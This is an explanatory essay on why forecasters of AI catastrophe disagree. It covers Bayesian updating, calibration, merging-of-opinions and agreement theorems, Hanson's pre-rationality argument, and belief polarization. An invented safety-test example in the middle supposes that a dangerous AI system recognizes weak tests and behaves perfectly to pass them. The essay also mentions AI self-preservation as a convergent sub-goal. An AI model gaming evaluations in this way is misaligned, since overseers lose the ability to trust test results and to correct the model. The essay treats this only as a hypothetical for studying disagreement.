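# Belief divergence among forecasters who update on shared evidence about AI risk

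## What does it mean for forecasters to update, disagree and be overconfident?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by some date. These estimates differ widely, even among people who know the subject and have heard each other's arguments. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 forecasters who disagreed about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" (roughly, human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median initial estimate was 0.10% in the skeptical group and 25% in the concerned group.

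The higher figure is 250 times the lower. A gap that large might come from different starting assumptions, different information, or forecasters using the same name for different events. It is not obvious that more evidence should shrink the gap, or that handling evidence correctly keeps a forecaster from becoming too sure. Answering these questions takes a little probability theory and some care with the word "confident", which has more than one meaning.

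The figures 0.10% and 25% are degrees of belief about an event that will either happen once or not at all. They aren't frequencies, because nobody can rerun the twenty-first century and count how often it ends badly. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently proposed this reading of probability in the 1920s, according to Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief*. On their view, a probability is a person's own assessment of how likely something is, given the evidence that person has.

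Ramsey and de Finetti required only that a person's degrees of belief cohere, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to dry weather breaks those laws. If that person pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry, they spend $1.20 to collect one dollar whatever the weather. Coherence still allows a forecaster to give catastrophe a probability of 0.10% or 25%, as long as the forecaster who gives it 25% also gives 75% to its absence.

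### Updating on evidence

Coherence also governs how beliefs should change. The probability a person gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. What connects them is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its opposite, or p/(1−p):

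posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a driver hears a grinding noise from her brakes on a damp morning and wonders whether the pads have worn out. Before the noise, she thought this 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that worn pads grind on 60% of damp mornings, while good pads grind on 10% of them because of surface rust on the discs. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6. Her posterior odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

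Her passenger agrees about how often each kind of pad grinds, but started with a probability of 2%. His odds go from 1/49 to 6/49, and his probability rises to about 11%. They still disagree, although both updated correctly on the same noise.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim are the natural logarithm of its odds, so they are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above. The noise adds ln 6, or about 1.79, to each listener's log-odds. The driver's rise from −1.39 to 0.41 and the passenger's from −3.89 to −2.10. The gap between them stays at 2.5 in log-odds but grows from 18 to 49 percentage points, so a statement that two people have moved apart needs to specify the scale.

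The choice of scale matters most near zero, where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. Going from 0.1% to 1% is a change of less than one percentage point, but it requires a likelihood ratio of about 10, slightly more than going from 25% to 75%. The two medians of 2023 correspond to log-odds of about −6.9 and −1.1. Moving the median skeptic to where the median concerned participant began would require evidence 333 times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. That is equivalent to a little over three independent clues, each as strong as the noise from the brakes.

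### Two senses of confidence

In ordinary speech, a forecaster is confident if they give a probability close to 0 or 1, or a narrow range for a quantity such as the year AI first becomes able to do a certain job.

Surveys often collect ranges of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked half of its respondents for the years by which an AI milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's three points to approximate how that person spread probability across all possible dates.

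The usual measure of narrowness is precision, which is one divided by the variance of the belief. Two forecasters might both name 2040 as their 50% year, but one puts the 10% and 90% years at 2030 and 2050, and the other at 2035 and 2045. If both beliefs are bell-shaped, the second forecaster's belief has half the standard deviation of the first's, a quarter of the variance, and four times the precision.

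A forecaster can have a narrow range around a probability that is far from both 0 and 1. For example, someone who is quite sure that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 50%. If confidence means nearness to 0 or 1, the median skeptic of 2023 was far more confident than the median concerned participant, who gave catastrophe a probability of 25%.

A single probability also does not show how much knowledge supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The observer knows that at least one and at most four of the six faces have a star, while a natural estimate from the visible faces is one in three. Lohn proposes splitting a forecaster's view of catastrophe into three shares that add up to one: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance.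 A forecast of 25% can then come from a forecaster who claims to know the odds (shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0) or from one who claims to know almost nothing (0.001, 0.003 and 0.996), because the probability depends only on the ratio of the first two shares.

Lohn advises policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as for a probability. These are different things, but Bayes' rule in odds form has no separate term for the strength of the evidence behind a probability. Two people who both start at 25% and give a new finding the same likelihood ratio will update by the same amount, however much each knew beforehand. If the better-informed person updates less, that is because the finding has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 for her. For example, someone who has already seen all six faces of the die learns nothing from looking again.

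### Calibration, and why nobody can check it here

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims she gives a 70% probability come true, about 20% of those she gives 20%, and about 95% of those she gives 95%. Forecasts of dates can be tested in a similar way. If she names the years by which she thinks an event has a 10% and a 90% chance of having happened, the true date should fall between those years in about 80% of her forecasts.

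Overprecision is a calibration error in which a forecaster's ranges are too narrow or her probabilities too extreme. The truth falls outside her ranges too often, or events she gives a 95% chance happen, say, only 80% of the time. "Overconfidence" can also mean an inflated opinion of one's own skill, but overprecision is what matters for the disagreement about AI. A forecaster can be modest about her skill and still give ranges half as wide as they should be.

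A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If five of ten claims are true, a forecaster who gives each claim 50% is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives 80% to the five true claims and 20% to the five false ones. She is less well calibrated, because all of her 80% claims and none of her 20% claims are true, but she is closer to the truth on every claim. Some philosophers consider calibration a poor measure of a person's beliefs because of cases like this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*.

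The test needs a large set of forecasts whose outcomes are known, and no such set exists for AI catastrophe. Lohn hopes that catastrophes will remain too rare to show which method of forecasting them is more accurate. Very low probabilities require an especially large set. About one in a thousand forecasts of 0.10% should come true, so judging them would take several thousand comparable forecasts.

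The question asked in 2023 is also difficult to score, because extinction would leave nobody to do the scoring and the other branch of the definition requires a collapse that lasts a million years. Asking people to bet would not reveal their beliefs, since nobody will ever be able to verify the claim.

Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the skeptics' view. The median skeptic gave that outcome a 99.9% probability and the median concerned participant gave it 75%, so it would favor the skeptic's forecast by a ratio of only 1.33. A catastrophe would favor the concerned participant's forecast by 250 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

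Researchers will be able to check forecasts about nearer events, including date ranges for AI milestones, against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* left open how much success on questions that resolve by 2030 should raise trust in a forecast for 2100.

### Where disagreement comes from

Two people who follow Bayes' rule can disagree because they have seen different evidence, define the event differently, interpret the same evidence differently, or started with different priors.

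Disagreements that come from different evidence are the easiest to resolve. If the passenger knows that a garage fitted new brake pads in the spring, he can tell the driver, and she will revise her estimate. AI experts also differ in which arguments they have encountered. Many of those surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. A reading list and a few long conversations can remove most of a difference like that, but not all of it, because years of building AI systems or forecasting elections leave people with impressions that are hard to convey. Still, a 250-fold gap that remains after people have shared their evidence needs some other explanation.

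Forecasters can use the same phrase to mean different things. Rosenberg and colleagues counted human extinction as an existential catastrophe, along with any collapse, beginning before 2100, in which for at least a million years either world output stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population stays below one million. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", within 100 years in one version and with no time limit in others. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but kept several billion people alive in comfort, that would plausibly count as a catastrophe under the disempowerment wording, but it would not count under the other. One person could therefore give very different answers to the two questions without contradicting herself.

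It is easy to slip from one definition to another. Lohn suspects that imprecise terms cause part of the disagreement about AI risk, but first describes the 25% as a probability of existential catastrophe and a few pages later as a probability of extinction. The participants in the 2023 study all had the same written definition, so wording should account for rather little of the gap between their two medians.

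Forecasters who read the same evidence differently disagree about its likelihood ratio. If the passenger thinks that rust makes good pads grind on 40% of damp mornings, not 10%, the noise multiplies his odds by only 1.5. With AI, the evidence is often an argument. A forecaster who trusts long chains of theoretical reasoning will give a large likelihood ratio to a careful argument that advanced AI would seek power, while one who thinks that clever people can build such an argument for almost any conclusion will give it a ratio near 1. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they have different priors about how often arguments of that kind turn out to be right. Disputes over how to read evidence often come from different priors about some other question.

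Priors are the hardest to argue about. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two starting points for thinking about AI: that the world usually changes slowly, and that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, including large mammals on most continents. There may be no neutral prior that both sides could start from instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides up to one foot long. Someone who knows nothing more, and spreads her belief evenly over the possible lengths, gives a probability of 1/2 to a side shorter than half a foot. A cube with such a side has a face smaller than a quarter of a square foot and a volume below an eighth of a cubic foot, so she would give the same outcome a probability of 1/4 if she spread her belief evenly over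 areas, and 1/8 if she spread it over volumes. A forecaster who is ignorant about AI has the same problem. Her starting probability of catastrophe is 50% if she splits her belief evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, but 67% if she splits it evenly between extinction, collapse and neither.

Some critics conclude that a person in complete ignorance should give a range of probabilities, or none. Other philosophers hold that a body of evidence supports a claim to a definite degree regardless of what anyone thinks, just as the evidence in a criminal case may point to one suspect more strongly than another. If this second view is right, at least one of the two 2023 medians does not match what the evidence supports, even if both groups updated correctly from their priors. The economist Eric Van den Steen, whose model describes how people can update correctly and still become overconfident,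 lets people start from different priors and does not treat the difference as a mistake.

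## Should the same evidence bring forecasters with different priors together?

Shared evidence can move forecasters with different priors further apart, so Van den Steen's starting point still matters. Suppose a skeptic starts at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster at 25%, the two medians of 2023, and both learn of a finding that they consider ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The skeptic's odds rise from 1/999 to 10/999, or about 1%. The concerned forecaster's odds rise from 1/3 to 10/3, or about 77%. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 76, even though they agree completely about how strong the evidence is.

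Stronger evidence eventually reverses this, but it has to be very strong:

| Likelihood ratio | Skeptic | Concerned forecaster | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3 | 5.8 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 25 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1% | 77% | 76 | 5.8 |
| 55 | 5% | 95% | 90 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.7% | 50 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99.97% | 9 | 5.8 |

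The gap is widest at a ratio of about 55, where the two probabilities are equally far above and below 50%. It doesn't fall below its original 25 points until the ratio passes 3,000, which would take between four and five independent clues as strong as the noise from the brakes. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap in percentage points immediately, because both probabilities fall toward zero. The gap in log-odds stays at 5.8 throughout.

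Two forecasters' percentages can move apart after the same news even if neither reasoned badly. A change in the gap between their log-odds is more informative, because it means that they interpreted the news differently or that at least one of them made a mistake.

However, neither forecaster should expect the percentages to move apart. Imagine a test that gives an alarming result 50% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 5% of the time if it is not. The skeptic thinks an alarming result has a 5% chance. That result would raise the concerned forecaster's estimate to 77%, while a reassuring one would lower it to 15%, so on average he expects her to end up at about 18%. She gives an alarming result a 16% chance, and on average expects him to rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Each expects the test, on average, to move the other toward their own view and narrow the gap. This holds for any evidence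 on a single yes-or-no claim if both agree on the likelihoods.

### Merging with endless evidence

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known general result on this subject in a 1962 paper, "Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information". Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarized it: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

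The exact version, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out in an online lecture, concerns two people who watch the same endless series of observations x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. One has a prior P over all the ways the series might go, and the other has a prior Q. The theorem requires that P never rule out anything Q allows: whenever P(A) = 0 for some event A, Q(A) = 0 too. Let dₙ be the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, once both have seen n observations:

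dₙ = max over all A of | P(A given x₁ … xₙ) − Q(A given x₁ … xₙ) |

Blackwell and Dubins proved that dₙ then goes to zero with probability one under Q. If each person allows for everything the other thinks possible, both can be certain from the start that their predictions about all future observations will converge.

The proof tracks a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observations so far were under Q than under P. Given the theorem's assumption, this ratio converges to a finite, positive number if Q is right. After that, new observations hardly favor one person over the other, so the two must be making nearly the same predictions. The theorem measures distance in probabilities, so it allows a log-odds gap of 5.8 to persist forever. Two people at 99.9999% and 99.9999997%, for example, have that gap but agree for every practical purpose.

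Blackwell and Dubins put no limit on how long convergence takes. QuantEcon simulated two observers of a coin, one of whom initially expected heads on one toss in nine and the other on eight in nine. In 80 runs, with the coin's bias drawn each time from the first observer's prior, the average distance between them after 2,000 tosses was still 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The five slowest runs all had coins that land heads less than four times in a thousand. The second observer initially thought such coins so improbable that she needed many tosses to take them seriously. Shared evidence may therefore be slow to settle disputes about rare events.

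Progress toward agreement need not be steady either. In another QuantEcon example, two people assign probabilities to five possible worlds. One gives each world 20%, while the other gives the first 0%, the next three 20% each and the last 40%. The distance between their beliefs is initially 0.20. They then learn whether the true world is among the first two or the last three. One expects this observation to increase the distance to 0.23 and the other expects 0.30, although a second observation that identifies the true world will reduce it to zero.

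On the headline question of AI catastrophe, the median skeptic and the median concerned participant each gave the other's expected outcome a probability above zero, so neither was too opinionated. But the theorem's condition covers every possible course of events, and a person can break it without calling any single event impossible. In QuantEcon's example, one observer is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and another is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Both think any toss could be heads or tails, but each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other is sure of, so no number of tosses will change either observer's mind. Two forecasters who were equally certain of rival theories of how AI develops would be in the same position.

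The requirement of endless data is a more serious obstacle. Forecasters have until 2100 at most, and a catastrophe would end the series sooner. They also have no repeated trials to learn from, as they would with coin tosses, because the twenty-first century happens only once. The theorem does guarantee agreement on anything the observations eventually settle, but they settle "catastrophe by 2100" only when a catastrophe happens or the date passes. People deciding what to do about AI need agreement before then, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

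### Agreement through conversation

Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors who see the same evidence, while the game theorist Robert Aumann considered people with the same prior who have seen different evidence. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two such people have common knowledge of each other's posteriors for a claim, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

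The proof starts with every way the world might be. Each person's information sorts these possible worlds into groups whose members that person can't tell apart. S is the smallest set of worlds that both people commonly know to contain the true one. It consists of whole groups under either person's sorting, because otherwise one of them would consider a world outside S possible.

1. The first person's posterior q₁ is common knowledge, so the claim takes up a share q₁ of the probability in every one of her groups inside S.
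2. If its share is q₁ in every group, its share is q₁ in S as a whole.
3. By the same reasoning with the second person's groups, its share of S is q₂.
4. Both people measure these shares with the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

The proof uses the common prior in its last step. With different priors, q₁ is the claim's share of S under the first person's prior and q₂ is its share under the second's, and the two numbers can be as far apart as you like. The driver and the passenger, who hear the same noise from the brakes, can therefore know each other's probabilities exactly and still disagree.

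Forecasters with a common prior can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, a key is equally likely to be in any of four drawers in a row, and Anna and Ben want to know whether it is in one of the two end drawers. Anna has learned that the key is in the left half of the row, so she says 1/2. Ben has looked in the fourth drawer and found it empty, so he says 1/3. Each knows what kind of information the other has and can work out the other's probability. But as far as Ben knows, the key may be in the third drawer. In that case Anna would know only that it was in the right half and couldn't tell whether Ben had found it, so Ben can't be sure that she knows his probability.

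Suppose Anna and Ben now take turns stating their probabilities. Ben says "one third", which makes it public that the fourth drawer is empty. If the key were in the third drawer, Anna would now know it, and her probability would drop to zero. Instead she repeats "one half", so Ben learns that the third drawer is empty too and raises his probability to one half.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this procedure always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and each has only finitely many possible states of information. Agreement can be slow. For any number n, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree on the next. The probability they agree on can also differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose two people each toss a coin in private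 and consider the claim that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so neither revises, although showing each other the coins would tell them whether the claim is true. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that stating probabilities almost always leads to the same answer as sharing the evidence.

Four decades later, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) went further, proving in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could be the beginning of a rational conversation between people with a common prior. The only exception is an exchange in which someone claims complete certainty and the other person does not immediately agree. A transcript in which two forecasters repeat 0.1% and 25% to each other for weeks would therefore not prove that their priors differ. It would also be weak evidence for a common prior, since the proof assumes whatever private information would produce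 the transcript.

The procedure is also hard to carry out. Ben could learn from Anna's "one half" only because he knew exactly what she might have seen. The essay *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* points out that one mistake about what the other person might have seen, at any step, invalidates the whole chain of inferences, and that people would find it much easier to tell each other their evidence. In an example from Aumann, someone who starts out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely will give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads whether she has seen one head, or three heads and a tail. A listener who hears only "two thirds" doesn't know how much weight to give it. A forecaster who hears "25%" for AI catastrophe has the same problem, and would do better to ask for the reasons.

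### Must rational people share a prior?

If people who share a prior should end up agreeing, persistent disagreement looks like evidence that people have different priors. Aumann attributed to the economist John Harsanyi the view that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. He saw possible evidence against this view in people who respect each other's opinions and still "disagree heartily", but he did not consider it conclusive, because each of them may suspect the other of a systematic bias.

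Aumann's proof requires more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that both know what they know, and that both update only on truths. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior and update properly, yet disagree openly when one of these conditions is not common knowledge. Real forecasters can hardly be sure of all four. The 250-fold gap of 2023 therefore does not prove that the forecasters had different priors, though different priors remain the simplest explanation given how much evidence and argument they shared.

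Philosophers and economists have not settled whether such a difference is legitimate. The subjectivist case that it is starts from the fact that neither Bayes' rule nor coherence determines which prior a person should start with. Morris (1995) asked why economists who accept that people have different preferences do not accept that they have different probabilities, when the standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both separately for each person.

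The economist Robin Hanson has offered one of the few detailed arguments on the other side. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, starts from the thought that a prior has to come from somewhere. If you learned that an experimenter had altered your brain to make you believe that fleas sing, you would not want to keep the belief. To reason about such cases, Hanson imagines each person at an earlier stage, before they know which priors they and everyone else will receive. He calls their beliefs at that stage a pre-prior, q. His condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is that a person's actual prior should match what the pre-prior implies once they learn who received which prior:

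q(E, given that I have prior P and you have prior P′) = P(E)

Suppose the two priors had been swapped. By the same condition, my probability for E would have been P′(E). If I believe the swap is unrelated to whether E is true, then E is equally probable in both cases, and P(E) must equal P′(E). Two people can have different priors for E only if each believes that their own prior arose in a way that tracked the truth about E and that the other's did not.

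Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can justify the disagreement by inherited temperament, because genes don't vary with the size of the universe. Likewise, an AI skeptic who thinks he was born calm and the concerned forecaster was born anxious should not keep a prior that depends on his disposition. If he thinks instead that years of studying technology have taught him something, he is claiming to have better information, which he can try to share.

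He could still resist Hanson's argument by disputing the origins of their priors. He might say that his way of thinking comes from a tradition with a good record of prediction and hers from a community that attracts people who are already alarmed, while she might say that his comes from a profession that rewards complacency. Hanson allows this, since he does not require people to have the same pre-prior. He concludes only that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. In a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson argued that the alternative, believing that one's own prior had a special origin, is hard to reconcile with ordinary genetic or cultural inheritance.

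The main objection is that a person can violate Hanson's condition without violating any law of probability. The essay *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an example from the writer Wei Dai, in which a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot knows this and updates correctly on everything it sees. It isn't pre-rational, because the programmer's flip gave no information about other coins, but Bayes' rule doesn't require it to change its prior, and Hanson's condition doesn't specify a new one. The essay agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position, but also raises the question of why a condition on pre-priors should bind anyone, given that no real person ever had one. In the discussion that followed, Hanson replied that a complete recipe for becoming rational is too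 much to ask, and that one can still make progress by collecting constraints one at a time.

Hanson's argument is a persuasive criticism of priors that rest on temperament, but it is much less help in finding the right prior. If the skeptic and the concerned forecaster both came to think that chance alone had given them their starting points, they would have to adopt the same prior, but they would still need a way to choose it. Averaging their probabilities of 0.1% and 25% gives about 12.6%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1.8%, and pre-rationality does not determine which method they should use.

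## When does the same evidence push reasonable forecasters apart?

Two forecasters can move apart, even in log-odds, after seeing the same finding, without either making a mistake. This happens when they assign the finding different likelihood ratios because they disagree about something else that determines how to interpret it.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives a simple example of the same evidence moving two people in opposite directions. Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is ahead, and they agree about what good chess looks like. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she raises her probability that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob lowers his because he thinks Smith is playing black.

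### A safety test with two readings

Here is an invented example about AI. A developer puts a new system through a set of safety tests, and the system passes. Two forecasters want to know whether it is dangerous. The second matter is whether the tests are revealing, meaning that they usually bring dangerous behavior to light. Both forecasters accept these probabilities of a pass:

| | Tests are revealing | Tests are not revealing |
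|---|---|---|
| System is dangerous | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| System is harmless | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The odd figure, 0.95, depends on the assumption that a dangerous system can recognize an unrevealing test and behave perfectly, while a harmless one makes an occasional clumsy mistake.

The concerned forecaster starts with a 25% probability that the system is dangerous and a 10% probability that the tests are revealing. To find her likelihood ratio, she averages over the two kinds of test:

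P(pass if dangerous) = 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.875

P(pass if harmless) = 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.81

Her ratio is 0.875/0.81, or 1.08, and her probability of danger rises to 26.5%. The skeptic starts with a 1% probability of danger and an 80% probability that the tests are revealing. The same calculation gives 0.35 and 0.88 for him, so his ratio is 0.40 and his probability of danger falls to 0.4%. The gap between their log-odds grows from 3.5 to 4.5.

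They also disagree more about whether the tests are revealing. Her probability drops from 10% to 8.8%, and his rises from 80% to 81.7%.

A failed test would have brought them closer. Her estimate would have fallen to 18% and his risen to 5.2%, cutting the gap in log-odds to 1.4. But the skeptic thinks a pass has an 87% chance, and on average he expects the test to move her from 25% to 25.4%, slightly further from his own view. When forecasters agree on the likelihoods, each expects new evidence to bring the other closer. These two disagree on the likelihoods, so neither can assume that it will.

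### Which structures allow opposite updates

Jern and colleagues used Bayesian networks to work out when the same evidence can push two people's beliefs apart. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain matter, arrows showing which matters depend on which, and a table of probabilities for each node. They assumed that both people accept the same diagram and tables, except for their priors on the root nodes, which have no arrows leading into them.

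The simplest network has a yes-or-no hypothesis H with an arrow to the data D. Jern and colleagues added a third variable V in seven different ways and sorted the resulting eight networks into two families:

| How V enters | AI example | Can two people update in opposite directions? |
|---|---|---|
| There is no V | A test whose error rates everyone accepts | No |
| V bears only on H | Commercial pressure makes dangerous systems more likely, but does not affect the test | No |
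| V lies between H and D | A dangerous system tends to seek power, and the test picks up power-seeking | No |
| V is a second cause of D | Whether the tests are revealing | Yes |
| H and D both depend on V | How strongly a system pursues goals determines both whether it counts as dangerous and how it scores | Yes |
| V affects H, and V and H both affect D | A general view of technology shapes both the expected danger and what an accident would mean | Yes |

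In the networks where opposite updates are impossible, every path from a root node to the data runs through the hypothesis. The two people's different priors can affect D only through H, so once H is fixed, they assign the same probabilities to the data. They therefore have the same likelihood ratio and must update in the same direction. In the other three networks, a root node also reaches the data by a path that avoids H. Each person then averages over V with their own weights, as the two forecasters did with the safety test, so their likelihood ratios can fall on opposite sides of 1.

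Jern and colleagues found that any Bayesian network that rules out two people moving apart on the same evidence also rules out their moving toward each other. If a report makes a skeptic more worried and a concerned forecaster less worried, the two must disagree about something besides the main question, just as forecasters who move apart must. Many psychologists had assumed that moving apart is always irrational, while moving toward each other can be sensible.

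Two people can update in opposite directions even when the probabilities are not carefully chosen. Jern and colleagues drew probabilities at random for the three permissive networks, 20,000 times for each setting, and two simulated people moved apart in between 4.8% and 11.7% of trials. Probabilities in real disputes are not random, so these rates are a poor guide to how often forecasters should expect to move apart.

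### The death penalty experiment

The belief that polarization is irrational comes largely from a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups came away more convinced of their original views on deterrence.

Jern and colleagues describe two ways sensible people could have done this. In the first, Alice gives an 80% probability to deterrence but thinks most experts disagree with her. She also thinks researchers tend to find what they expect. If the experts are right, a study reaches the correct answer 90% of the time, but if they are wrong, their bias offsets the evidence and a study is no better than a coin toss. Two studies are much more likely to contradict each other if they are coin tosses than if they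 are 90% accurate. The conflict therefore suggests that the experts are wrong, which for Alice means that the death penalty probably deters crime. With the numbers Jern and colleagues chose, her probability rises to about 88%, while that of Bob, whose beliefs mirror hers, falls from 20% to about 12%.

In the second explanation, Alice and Bob can diverge without distrusting researchers. Suppose the strength of deterrence ranges from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong), and "it works" means a 3 or a 4. Each study reports the true strength 70% of the time and each wrong value 10% of the time. One study reports a 1 and the other a 4, so at least one is wrong. Alice already considered a 4 six times as probable as a 1, so she thinks the study that reported a 1 is probably wrong. Her probability that deterrence works rises from 80% to about 85%, while Bob's falls from 20% to about 15%.

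This second case could easily arise with AI. The question "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" reduces a range of possible worlds to a yes or a no, so two forecasters can move apart on it even if they agree completely about how reliable each study is.

Neither explanation fits the 1979 data perfectly. Both predict that opponents and supporters will move in the same direction after the first study and separate only after the second. That happened when the first study was unfavorable to the death penalty. But when the favorable study came first, supporters who then read the unfavorable one became slightly more convinced, which is inconsistent with both explanations. Lord and his colleagues published no measure of the spread in their results, so this may be noise. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment cannot rule out their explanations.

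An experiment published by the psychologist Scott Plous in 1991 is closer to the argument about AI. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical accounts of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power is safe, and opponents surer that it isn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters expected breakdowns even at a safe plant and saw the containment as a success, while the opponents thought a safe plant would not break down at all. Forecasters could split the same way over an AI system that misbehaves and is caught in time.

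Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason this way in an experiment that let them control what participants believed. They showed 417 people recruited online a chart of how common four diseases were among patients with certain symptoms. The diseases belonged to two classes, and participants had to judge which class a patient's disease was in. They then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result named a common disease from the class the chart favored, and the other named a rare disease from the other class. The sensible response was to dismiss the second result as an error and become more certain. In another condition, the sensible response was to become less certain, and in a control condition the results should have canceled out.

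On average, participants moved in the predicted directions, but many individuals did not. Among those reminded that both tests couldn't be right, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% of controls, and 63% became less certain when they should have, compared with 39% of controls. Without the reminder, the most common response among participants who should have become more certain was to become less certain. The experiment is good evidence that background beliefs influence how people read mixed evidence, but weaker evidence that people generally read it correctly.

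### What polarization can and cannot prove

*Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) goes further than Jern and colleagues, arguing that an unbiased Bayesian population should often polarize in the kind of experiment that finds polarization. Other experiments do not find it, and an earlier version of the paper, *When do populations polarize?*, argues that rival theories fail to account for both results because they predict either too much polarization or too little. On this account, two groups moving apart after seeing the same evidence does not show that either group read it in a biased way. They may still have done so, since a biased reader and an unbiased one can end up at the same number.

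A clever enough theorist could invent background beliefs that make any update look reasonable. Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring those beliefs. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of opinion on climate change, fitted Bayesian networks to experimental data to identify which factors contributed to polarization.

Some patterns of updating also violate Bayes' rule whatever a person's background beliefs. Jern and colleagues mention a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green. This is incoherent because if one possible result raises the probability of a claim, another must lower it.

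This condition is demanding for the concerned forecaster in the safety-test example. She treated a pass as slight evidence of danger, so she has to treat a failure as evidence of safety and lower her estimate from 25% to 18%. She would reason that a dangerous system would have hidden its faults, so one that fails is probably just clumsy. Some people may accept that. Someone who says that a pass proves nothing because the system might be pretending, and that a failure proves it is dangerous, has to treat a pass as at least slightly reassuring to be coherent. We can check whether forecasters meet this condition by asking them before the test how each result would change their estimates.

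Kevin Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* raises a related objection to rational explanations of polarization. Standard Bayesian updating has the martingale property: the average of a person's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must equal her probability now. The concerned forecaster satisfies this, because she gives 83% to a pass that would take her to 26.5% and 17% to a failure that would take her to 18%, which averages to her current 25%. Dorst points out that people sort themselves into like-minded groups and that their beliefs then often shift in ways they could have predicted. If a graduate joins a group of AI safety researchers and foresees that a year there will make her more worried, then by this standard she should be more worried already. A second matter, such as the quality of a test, can explain why two people move apart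 after a particular result, but not why either could have predicted the direction of their own shift.

### When endless evidence does not help

With enough testing, the two forecasters in the example would agree. The four cells of the table have different pass rates, so after thousands of independent tests the share of passes would be close to 20%, 80%, 90% or 95%, and both would know which cell applied. This works only because they know the four pass rates exactly, whereas nobody knows how often a dangerous AI system would pass a given test.

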